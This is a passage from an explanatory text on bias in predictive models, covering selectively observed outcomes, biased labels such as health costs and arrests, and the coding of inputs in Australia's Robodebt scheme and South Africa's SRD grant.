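Some patients with the syndrome, especially those with unstable angina, have a normal electrocardiogram. A doctor who catheterises someone with a normal recording usually has another reason, such as symptoms or a blood test, that isn't in the model's data. Suppose a disease that doesn't show on the recording affects 5 percent of patients. Of 1,000 patients with normal recordings, 50 have the disease. Doctors test 40 of these 50 because of their symptoms, along with 40 of the other 950, so half of the tested patients have the disease. Doctors also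 test all of another 1,000 patients, whose recordings are abnormal, and find the disease in 5 percent. A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal recording is a sign of the disease, even though only ten of the 920 untested patients with normal recordings have it.

To check this explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for each form of the syndrome on almost 18,000 recordings from patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had had their arteries examined. They then applied these models to the untested American patients.

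| Condition the model learned to predict | AUC for 30-day events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic pattern on the recording | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without the classic pattern | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |

Among the tenth of patients the blocked-artery model scored highest, 30.5 percent had an event, compared with 2.7 percent in the lowest tenth. The pattern was reversed for the unstable angina model, with 5.7 percent in the highest tenth and 34.3 percent in the lowest. Unstable angina made up about 70 percent of the syndrome cases in the Chongqing training data, which helps explain why the model covering all forms of the syndrome did little better than guessing.

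The researchers also tried reweighting in a simulation where they controlled who got tested. Weights based on the model's own input left the AUC unchanged at 0.378. Weights that also used the hidden reason for testing raised it to 0.638, but a hospital would rarely have a record of that reason. Training only on the kind of disease that shows up in the input also gave 0.638.

Neither approach recovers unstable angina from the electrocardiogram. Even among the Chongqing patients, the model trained to predict it scored only 0.618 on that label, compared with 0.908 for heart attacks with the classic pattern. A hospital that predicts only visible heart attacks will get a sensible ranking, but it will need symptoms and blood tests to find many of the patients with unstable angina.

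Events within 30 days are an imperfect check, since not every missed case leads to one and some events have other causes, but the pattern also held when deaths were the only events counted. The study does not compare patients by race or sex. In its simulation, the failure grew as testing became more selective, so a group that doctors test only on strong suspicion would probably fare worse under such a model.

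### Comparing strict and lenient decision makers

Some missing outcomes would have been observed if someone else had decided the case. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants with similar files to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 (10 percent) fail to appear in court. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 (15 percent) fail to appear.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences in a method they call contraction. An analyst takes the 80 people whom the lenient judge released, removes the 20 the model rates riskiest, and counts the failures among the remaining 60. If there are fewer than 6, the model has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The calculation uses only outcomes the court observed.

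Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0 percent of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed people in order of the model's predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3 percent.

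The study's best-known estimate is that a model could cut the number of people in jail by about 42 percent without any rise in failures to appear. This estimate is less secure because the policy would release people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to fill in their outcomes from released defendants with similar files. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the strong assumption that judges saw nothing important beyond what was in the files. They report broadly similar results even when they assumed that unrecorded facts mattered a great deal.

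Comparing a model with a judge is not enough to estimate how all defendants would behave. In the two-judge example, the 20 people whom the lenient judge jailed might all have appeared or all have failed to appear, so the overall failure rate lies between 12 and 32 percent. An analyst can narrow this range by extending the trend between the two judges. The failure rate among released defendants rose from 10 to 15 percent as the release rate rose from 60 to 80 percent, which suggests 20 percent if judges released everyone.

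Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give conditions under which a formula yields the exact rate:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = Cov(*DY*, *Z* | *X*) / Cov(*D*, *Z* | *X*)

Here *Z* is the judge, and Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges, the formula divides the 6 extra failures by the 20 extra releases and gives 30 percent. It is correct only if unrecorded facts that make a defendant riskier are unrelated to how much the judges differ over releasing him. If both judges release the safest people first, the 20 extra defendants are riskier than those both would release, and the formula can give the wrong rate. Chen, Li and Mao consider such conditions too strong for many settings and also derive bounds that don't require them.

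Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extended the trend across 268 New York bail judges and 595,186 cases, separately for Black and white defendants, to test whether a model trained only on released defendants would treat equally risky people alike. The model did not use race as an input. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, it recommended releasing white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

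An analyst who looked only at released defendants would have estimated the gap to be 1.2 points lower, so selective labels hid little of the discrimination in this case. One likely reason is that New York judges released 73 percent of defendants, so most outcomes were known. By contrast, the benefit office in the example checked only 5 percent of claims in one group and 15 percent in the other.

All these methods require cases to be assigned to decision-makers almost at random. Courts often meet this condition because the judge on duty takes whatever cases arrive. A child welfare hotline may not, since different kinds of calls come in on different shifts.

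### Filling in the missing labels

Chang and Wiens propose training a model on tested patients and using it to estimate how likely each untested patient is to be ill. The method then refits the model to the known labels and these estimates together, accounting for each patient's estimated chance of being tested, and repeats until the results settle. It assumes that the patient data contain everything needed to predict the illness, and that group membership affects testing but has no effect on the illness beyond what those data capture.

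In one simulation, one group had half the illness rate of the other but was twice as likely to be tested. A model that counted untested people as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657, and the new method raised it to 0.787. Dropping the untested people gave a higher AUC, 0.815, but the worst gap in accuracy between the groups was 0.083, compared with 0.060 for the new method. The researchers also took hospital records in which about 90 percent of patients had been tested for sepsis and hid some of the results. On these records the new method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every label. But the method cannot learn anything about kinds of patients who are never tested.

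Where experts agree, their judgement can fill in some of the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which gets more than 15,000 calls a year. The label was whether the county removed the child from home within two years, and it existed only for calls that workers had passed on for investigation. The researchers first built a model to predict the workers' decisions. If a call had less than a 5 percent predicted chance of investigation, they relied on the workers' judgement and filled in the missing label as "no removal".

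On the real data this made little difference, because few calls were so clear-cut. It helped much more on partly artificial data, in which the researchers had made the workers' confident refusals correct. The method relies on those refusals being correct, which cannot be confirmed from the hotline's records because nobody investigated those calls.

The later study *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) also used cases that workers consistently chose to investigate, and checked that the pattern was not due to just one or two workers. On 46,544 calls, this made the model better at finding families to whom the county later offered services, and about as good as before at predicting removals. The researchers then simulated emergency staff who wrongly turned away women. The method still worked when half of the staff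 turned away every woman, but when all of them did, its AUC fell to 0.602, compared with 0.795 for a model that ignored the staff's opinions. Experts may agree because they share a prejudice, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether to trust their agreement.

### Checking a random sample

The most dependable remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. Day and colleagues repeat a standard recommendation that researchers give the definitive test to a random share of the people who screened negative. Because these people are chosen at random, unrecorded suspicions about who has the condition cannot distort the result.

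In the claimant example, suppose the office checks another 500 claims in each group, drawn at random from those it had not checked. It should find about 42 errors in group A and 46 in group B. Scaling these up to all unchecked claims and adding the errors already found gives an estimated error rate of 10 percent for both groups. About 19 times in 20, the estimate for each group would fall between roughly 8 and 12 percent, a range narrow enough to show that both earlier comparisons were wrong.

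The sample gives the right answer only if the check finds errors equally well in both groups and the people sampled take part. In the prostate study, 17 men with a positive screening result withdrew before their biopsy.

Random checks also burden people whom nobody suspects. Of the 500 extra claimants in group A, about 458 would have done nothing wrong, yet they would have to find documents, answer questions about their households and perhaps worry about losing their income. For a family reported to a hotline, the check is an investigation into possible child abuse, which Allegheny County recognises as a heavy burden. A biopsy is invasive, and Day and colleagues note that giving such a test to everyone can be unethical. In bail and lending, a random check would mean releasing a defendant whom the court would normally detain or granting a loan that the lender would normally refuse. The person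 selected usually gains, but much of the risk falls on possible victims or the lender.

A milder check can reduce the burden. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers followed the other 74 to see whether signs of a clot appeared later. But a weaker check for people with negative results can miss cases and make the scan look more accurate than it is.

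The extra checks burden small groups more, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many people the office checks and much less on their share of the group. In group A, 500 extra checks reached only one claimant in twenty. To get an equally precise estimate for a minority of 1,000 claimants, the office would have to check about a third of them.

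## Choosing the outcome the system predicts

Even an office that checked every benefit claim would have to decide which outcome its model should predict. Suppose a manager asks for a model that finds fraud. The database has no column for fraud, so a programmer uses the column showing whether an official cut the payment after a check as the label. That label groups claimants who hid a second income with those who misread a form and those whose payment the office itself had miscalculated. The office still calls the model's output a fraud score. If recent immigrants misread forms more often, the model will learn to rate them as likely fraudsters.

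*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes the same step in other organisations. An employer that wants the most qualified applicants builds a model to predict performance reviews or sales. A health system that wants to treat high-risk patients early predicts which patients will cost the most. Such aims are hard to measure, and organisations also like to reuse data they collected for other purposes.

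### When a label is biased

Few labels match their construct perfectly, and a mismatch becomes a bias when it differs between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formula for this. With *C* for the construct, *L* for the label and *G* for group membership, the label is biased if for some group *g*

P(*L* = *C* | *G* = *g*) ≠ P(*L* = *C* | *G* ≠ *g*)

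In words, the label is right more often for some people than for others, depending on their group.

The formula can miss a bias when the label's errors go in opposite directions in the two groups. Suppose 20 of 100 people in each group are ill. In the first group, the records miss 10 of the ill people. In the second, they include all 20 but also list 10 healthy people as ill. The label is right for 90 people in each group, so the formula shows no bias, yet the records list three times as many ill people in the second group as in the first. It is safer to compare the groups on how often the label misses people who have the outcome and, separately, on how often it counts people who don't.

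Whether a label is biased also depends on its purpose. A tax record may be an excellent label for income and a poor one for skill. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the data don't contain the construct the label is meant to measure.

Random errors in the label do less harm than systematic ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the true outcome only by noise unrelated to the inputs, adding inputs will not in general make predictions of the true outcome worse. If the errors are systematic, a developer can sometimes predict the true outcome better by leaving an input out.

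### A wrong label and a badly measured one

A hospital that uses spending as its label for medical need has chosen the wrong measure, a problem Li and colleagues call a construct gap. Bills don't record how ill patients are, however accurate they may be, so the hospital has to find another label.

A hospital that predicts blood oxygen from oximeter readings has chosen the right outcome, but oximeters measure it less accurately in Black patients. Li and colleagues call this label measurement bias. The hospital can keep blood oxygen as its label and measure it more accurately.

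Many labels have both a construct gap and bias from human judgement. If an employer uses past promotions as a label for skill, the label has a construct gap because promotion also depends on who left and when. It also reflects the prejudices of the managers who made the decisions. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as a separate source of label bias. Judgement affects labels even in radiology, where one might expect a firm answer. Radiologists routinely disagree about the same scan, so the label treated as correct depends partly on who read it.

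### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the inputs, label and scores of a commercial algorithm in everyday use, which outside researchers rarely get.

The algorithm chose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on software to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. This one used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the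 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers compared each score with the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict, mainly by counting active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

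As a prediction of cost, the algorithm treated the two groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared the scores with the label would have found little wrong. The trouble was in the link between cost and illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. (Over the whole sample they cost more, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. A glance at the averages would have been reassuring.)

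Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, since every patient in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as poor transport, and work or child care that conflicts with appointments. They also point to interactions between patients and doctors. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. The study does not measure how much each cause contributes, but it does show that Black patients had lower spending on surgery and specialists and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if treatment often came late.

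#### The simulation and the retrained models

In this study, Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the original algorithm placed above the 97th percentile. In a simulation, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above that cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, and the Black share rose to 46.5 percent. The swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses in the coming year rather than a model's predictions, and a hospital cannot know those illnesses when it enrols people. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital should not expect the same increase from changing the outcome its algorithm predicts.

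For the other comparison, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, changing only the label. They used two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table shows which patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile and what share of total cost and illness those patients accounted for.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
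|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the predicted outcome from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top-scoring group. That group's share of all chronic illness rose by about 40 percent, and its share of total cost fell by about a quarter.

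Cost was an understandable choice, since the programme aims partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence suggests that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent crises that end in hospital, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a better label even for a hospital that cared only about savings.

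Doctors made the enrollment decision for most patients above the 55th percentile, so they could have corrected for the scores, but their decisions made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score level.

These enrolment figures come from one hospital system. The vendor repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Using a label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The pattern therefore extended beyond one hospital system, though changes in who enrols might be quite different at other hospitals.

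The count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because it depends on diagnoses. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the real difference at equal scores was larger than the recorded one, which was 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

### Diagnoses, X-ray grades and arrests

A large American health survey allows a cleaner test of diagnosis as a label, because participants report whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes and also have their blood tested. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data from 2011 to 2018 on 18,000 people aged 18 to 70. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They then checked its scores against a fuller label that counted anyone with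 a diagnosis or a positive blood test.

The model understated the risk of diabetes in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. One likely reason is unequal access to care. Black patients, for example, visit primary care doctors less often than white patients in similar health. Giving the model each person's race didn't solve the problem, because the model was trained on diagnoses and so learned how often doctors diagnose each group.

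Errors of this kind can determine who gets a test. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research suggesting that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent. With that threshold, someone with a true risk of 2 percent but a score of 1 percent would go without a test.

Earlier software for assessing knee arthritis learned to copy the grades that doctors give to the damage on X-rays. Those grades are a doubtful label, because Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, or the grades might miss something inside it. To investigate, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021) trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays instead. The doctors' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap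 in pain, and the model's scores accounted for 43 percent.

The X-rays evidently showed signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and pain scores are subjective, but in this study patients' reports of pain seem to have been a better guide to the knee's condition than the experts' grades. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the study as novel because the researchers built their algorithm to remedy a health disparity.

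Arrest is harder to check, because no laboratory test can show who has committed a crime. American courts use risk scores to judge whether someone will offend again, but the scores usually predict a new arrest. Police have wide discretion over drug and traffic offences, so researchers who test these tools often count only arrests for violence, which they expect to be less biased. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined that expectation in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They calculated how often police made an arrest in about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. About 2.7 million of the incidents were simple assaults, and 9,181 were murders.

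Within the same state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, the reverse of the pattern in Seattle's drug arrests. If a court used arrests for assault as its label, a white offender would tend to look riskier than a Black offender who behaved the same way.

Most of the difference in arrest rates came from where the crimes happened, since police made fewer arrests in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or that residents who have long experienced discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate. The data cannot show which explanation is right. If the first is, the low arrest rate that seems to favour Black offenders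 is also a sign that the police are failing Black victims.

When the researchers used regressions to compare similar crimes, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and direction depending on which crimes they included. An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger similarly found that incidents were less likely overall to end in arrest when the offender was Black, but that when Black and white people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. A court therefore cannot correct the label by multiplying arrests by one number for each race.

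Arrest also has problems as a label beyond race. Arrest rates varied widely between places and types of crime, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that scores based on arrests can severely understate the risk of reoffending for some groups, such as sex offenders. Their data exclude unreported crimes, so they cannot measure how far arrests fall short of offending.

### How more data can make matters worse

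Extra ratings from the same source did not improve Suresh and Guttag's hiring model. Li and colleagues tested whether extra data with a biased label can do harm. In their experiments, software started with ten labelled cases and then selected more cases to be labelled.

The first experiment used American census data from 1994, with a label showing whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. Li and colleagues supposed that an employer wanted to know something else, such as whether people's skills deserved a high income, and that equal shares of men and women would qualify. To simulate this, they changed the labels of randomly chosen low-income women until the shares matched. They trained the model only on the original income labels. One method they tried picks new cases that should improve both fairness and accuracy.

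The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against income, and the gap narrowed with more data. But it was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated construct, and that gap widened. A developer who saw only the income figures would have thought the extra data was helping. Software that compared accuracy using those figures to find the worse-served group would have picked men.

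The second experiment used 1,471 tweets that crowd workers had marked as offensive or not. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the worker with the largest gap in accuracy between tweets in African American English and other tweets. Their standard was a set of labels from an earlier project, in which several workers had judged each tweet in context. As the training data grew, the gap in accuracy shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the standard. Both experiments deliberately built in a strong bias, so they show that the problem can occur but don't measure how common it is.

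When records miss more cases in one group than in another, adding data can make a model more likely to learn a false difference between the groups. Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two groups are ill, and the records include every ill person in group A but only half of those in group B. With 50 records per group, the recorded rate will usually fall between 9 and 31 percent in group A and between 2 and 18 percent in group B. Because these ranges overlap, a model that ignores weakly supported differences may correctly treat the groups alike. With 5,000 records per group, the ranges shrink to about 19 to 21 percent and 9 to 11 percent, and the model learns, with good statistical support, that illness is less common in group B, although the true rates are equal.

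### A procedure for choosing a label

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach have brought ideas about measurement from the social sciences into this debate. They argue that anyone who uses a recorded quantity in place of something unobservable, called a construct, has made a measurement and has to defend it as one. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) build on this by dividing a project into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the recorded data will represent the construct. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the result. The usual accuracy tests check only the prediction step. Every project includes a measurement step, but many developers do it unknowingly when they choose which column of data to predict.

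The following procedure makes that step explicit. The examples come mostly from care management.

1. *Write down the construct.* Do this before looking at the database. "Health need" is too vague to test. "Emergencies in the next year that extra nursing could prevent" is precise enough for a nurse and an accountant to argue about.
2. *List candidate labels.* These might be total cost, avoidable cost, chronic conditions and patients' own reports of their health. With only one candidate there is nothing to compare.
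3. *Trace what produces each one.* A cost appears only if the patient reaches a clinic, the clinic provides treatment and someone sends a bill. For each of these, ask whether it is equally likely in every group.
4. *Test each label against an independent measure.* Compare both kinds of error, missed cases and false ones, group by group.
5. *Record who chose the label and why.* Include the candidates they rejected. A hospital that buys a "risk score" may otherwise never learn that a vendor decided years ago that risk meant cost.

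Checking how a label was produced should include looking at past decisions, because help that worked can hide the need for it. Suppose a school wants to find pupils who will fail without tutoring. In previous years, it tutored many of the weakest pupils, and some of them passed. The data records those pupils as successes, so a model trained on it may rate similar pupils as unlikely to fail, and they may not get a tutor. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect and list it as one of five problems with labels, alongside measurement error, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. Confounding here means that something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome.

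The fourth step is the hardest because the data usually don't include the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small subset of people if collecting it for everyone would cost too much. A few hundred blood tests may be too few to train a model, but they can be enough to check whether diagnoses miss more cases in one group than another.

Where even that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend several tests, though none of them proves that a label is sound. Developers can train a model on one label and see how well it predicts the others, as in the comparison of costs and chronic conditions. They can check that a label is unrelated to things that should not affect it. If a label for medical need goes up when people move closer to a hospital, it is measuring access. They can ask two raters to label the same cases and see how often the raters agree. They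 can also use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how large the errors in the label would have to be to change the conclusions.

Another test, which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child welfare, needs no data. The analyst imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and lists the concerns that would remain. For example, a perfect forecast of medical costs would still rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient. Since the forecast is already perfect, the problem must lie in the label.

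*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* addresses the same issue by asking only whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". This is the right question, but many developers would have answered yes in good faith about cost, which was the industry's standard. A written procedure at least requires them to state what they compared cost with.

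### Constructs with no agreed value

Calling a label biased assumes that it has a true value to match. Diabetes more or less has one, but merit does not. Members of a hiring committee may disagree about who is qualified because they value different things, and no test can settle which of them is right. A university that wants to admit students who will succeed can predict their grades, but many people would define success in other ways. A sceptic could say that anyone who calls such a label biased is only expressing a preference for another definition.

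The census experiment partly supports the sceptic. Li and colleagues' finding that bias grew depends on their assumption that equal shares of men and women deserved a high income. Someone who thought income fairly measured what people deserve would see the same results as an improvement. Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is also a construct of this kind, which statistical formulas capture only imperfectly.

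People who cannot agree on how to define an outcome may still agree that certain things should play no part in the definition. Two head teachers might disagree about what makes a good teacher but accept that a rating should not depend on the teacher's surname. An employer can test whether ratings depend on surnames by giving managers identical files under different ones, without knowing anyone's true merit.

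A developer can test how much the choice of label matters by training models on several reasonable labels and comparing the people they select. If the models select mostly the same people, the choice does not need long debate. In the care management study, the choice changed the Black share of the top group from 14 to 27 percent, so someone with the authority to make that decision should make it openly. It also helps to name the score after what it predicts. If an employer calls it "predicted first-year sales" rather than "merit", people are more likely to ask whether sales are what the job is about.

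Sometimes there is nothing to measure. For example, some companies sell software that claims to read personality traits from a photograph of a face. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in their review of business analytics, trace the idea to physiognomy, a debunked theory that once served as a basis for scientific racism. They argue that trying to remove bias from such a tool makes no sense because the task itself rests on a prejudice. A developer who tried to define what the tool was meant to measure would have good reason to abandon it.

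## Choosing and coding the input variables

A benefit rule that predicts nothing has no label, so label bias cannot affect it. But someone still has to turn people's circumstances into numbers that the rule can use. Even income, which looks simple, requires a programmer to decide which payments count, over what period, and which record to trust when two disagree. Choices of this kind led to court cases over benefit systems in both Australia and South Africa.

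### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Robodebt is the common name for a programme in which the Australian government looked for benefit overpayments and demanded the money back. According to Services Australia, the responsible agency, it began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under several names until late 2019. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, which recipients reported themselves. The tax office had employers' reports of what they had paid, usually as a total for a longer period.

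When the two sources did not match, the agency often resorted to averaging. According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review if the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax data.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The review covers the full year, so it averages her employer's total of 26,000 dollars to 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, the averaged figures entitle her to only 50 dollars a fortnight. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of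 the 13 fortnights on benefits, or 5,850 dollars in all, although she owes nothing.

Averaging also understates her pay by 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she worked. She claimed nothing in those fortnights, so this error does not offset the first.

The yearly total in this example is accurate. The mistake comes from converting it to a shorter period on the assumption that earnings hardly vary, which is true of someone on a steady salary. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is unlikely to be true of people who don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to this error because the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, doesn't match the academic year. A student who finishes a course in November and starts a full-time job in January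 studies and earns wages in the same tax year.

The error therefore burdened people with irregular work, though the formula did not refer to any group. It probably also did more harm to people who had lost their old payslips, since the system averaged the pay of anyone who could not explain a mismatch. The commission called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in its preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In 2020 the government settled a class action and, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

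### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to adults under 60 with little or no income. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) sets out the rules. Applicants had to have "insufficient means", meaning they did not receive "income or financial support", and the threshold was 624 rand a month. The social security agency could check this with a declaration, a questionnaire, searches of government databases and enquiries to banks.

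That definition does not say which payments are income. The two organisations that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, argued that the agency counted all money that reached an applicant's account during the month. As the legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Suppose three housemates each send a fourth 220 rand to buy electricity for the house. His account receives 660 rand, which puts him over the threshold although he is no better off.

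He could not easily have corrected this, because the regulations barred people from submitting evidence on appeal that they had not given with their application. The government conceded in court that this made the appeal process too narrow.

The judgment records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter regulations took effect. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69 percent. The same regulations had lowered the income threshold and required everyone to apply online. The drop in approvals should therefore not be read as the effect of the bank checks.

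The government argued that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably, and that leaving out loans and substantial gifts could add up to 60 billion rand a year to the cost. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala agreed that a public benefit needs safeguards but said they must be reasonable and fair. According to Daily Maverick (2025), the court held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means other regular money that the recipient has a legal right to receive. The judge declared the rule on database checks invalid and struck down the bank test. Moonstone's *Court ruling on SRD grant could deepen the government's fiscal crisis* reports that the court found the bank test unfairly rigid.

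The court's definition would protect the man who buys the electricity. But under the same definition, a man whose brother gives him 5,000 rand every month would have no countable income. A bank record shows the amount of a deposit but not its purpose, so any rule that relies on bank records alone will misclassify one of these two men.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those affected could appeal and have the information corrected. The organisations replied that the databases had a 33 percent error rate and that 99 percent of appeals were rejected, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). These figures are one side's arguments,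 not court findings. The judges had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the grant.

### Why removing race or sex leaves substitutes

Developers who worry about discrimination often begin by deleting race or sex from a model's inputs, but the remaining inputs, which may number in the hundreds, usually still contain that information. Suppose half of all job applicants are women, and three facts, such as a certain degree, a career break and a type of voluntary work, each appear three times as often in women's files as in men's. An applicant with one of these facts has a 75 percent chance of being a woman. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, the odds for an applicant with all three are 27 to 1, or about 96 percent.

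If past managers marked women down, any combination of inputs that picks out women will help predict the managers' ratings, and the model will learn to use it in training, even if the word "woman" never appears in the inputs. Amazon had a hiring algorithm that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most people blamed this on biased hiring in the past.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that a model can also penalize women because the data leave out something that matters for the job and is more common among men. The model will then use signs of gender as a proxy for the missing information, even if every past rating was fair. An employer who sees such a penalty cannot tell from the penalty alone whether to correct the labels or collect a missing input.

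Deleting the substitutes as well is difficult, because most of them also carry information that the employer has good reason to want. A career break, for example, is evidence about both a person's sex and their recent experience. Modellers usually think that deleting such an input makes predictions less accurate, and that making a model fairer therefore reduces its accuracy, but they are assuming that the label is sound.

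### When leaving out an input improves prediction

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a rule for when a biased label makes it better to leave an input out. Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as offending, and *Y′* the label, such as arrest. *Z* is the input in question and *X* is all the others. Developers should leave *Z* out if

Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

This means that among people with the same other inputs, a higher *Z* is associated with a higher label value but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's score changes linearly with *Z*.

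The reason is easiest to see from how the scores move. Let *D* be the change in a person's score when the developer adds *Z* to the model. With plenty of data, the change in the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, is

E[*D*²] − 2E[*D* × *Y*]

where E means the average over everyone. The first term is the cost of moving scores around at all, and it is never negative. The second term lowers the error if the scores tend to move towards the truth. When the two covariances have opposite signs, the scores move the wrong way, and both terms add to the error. The formula also shows that the rule is a cautious one. Dropping an input can help even when it moves scores in the right direction, if it moves them too far.

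#### The policing model

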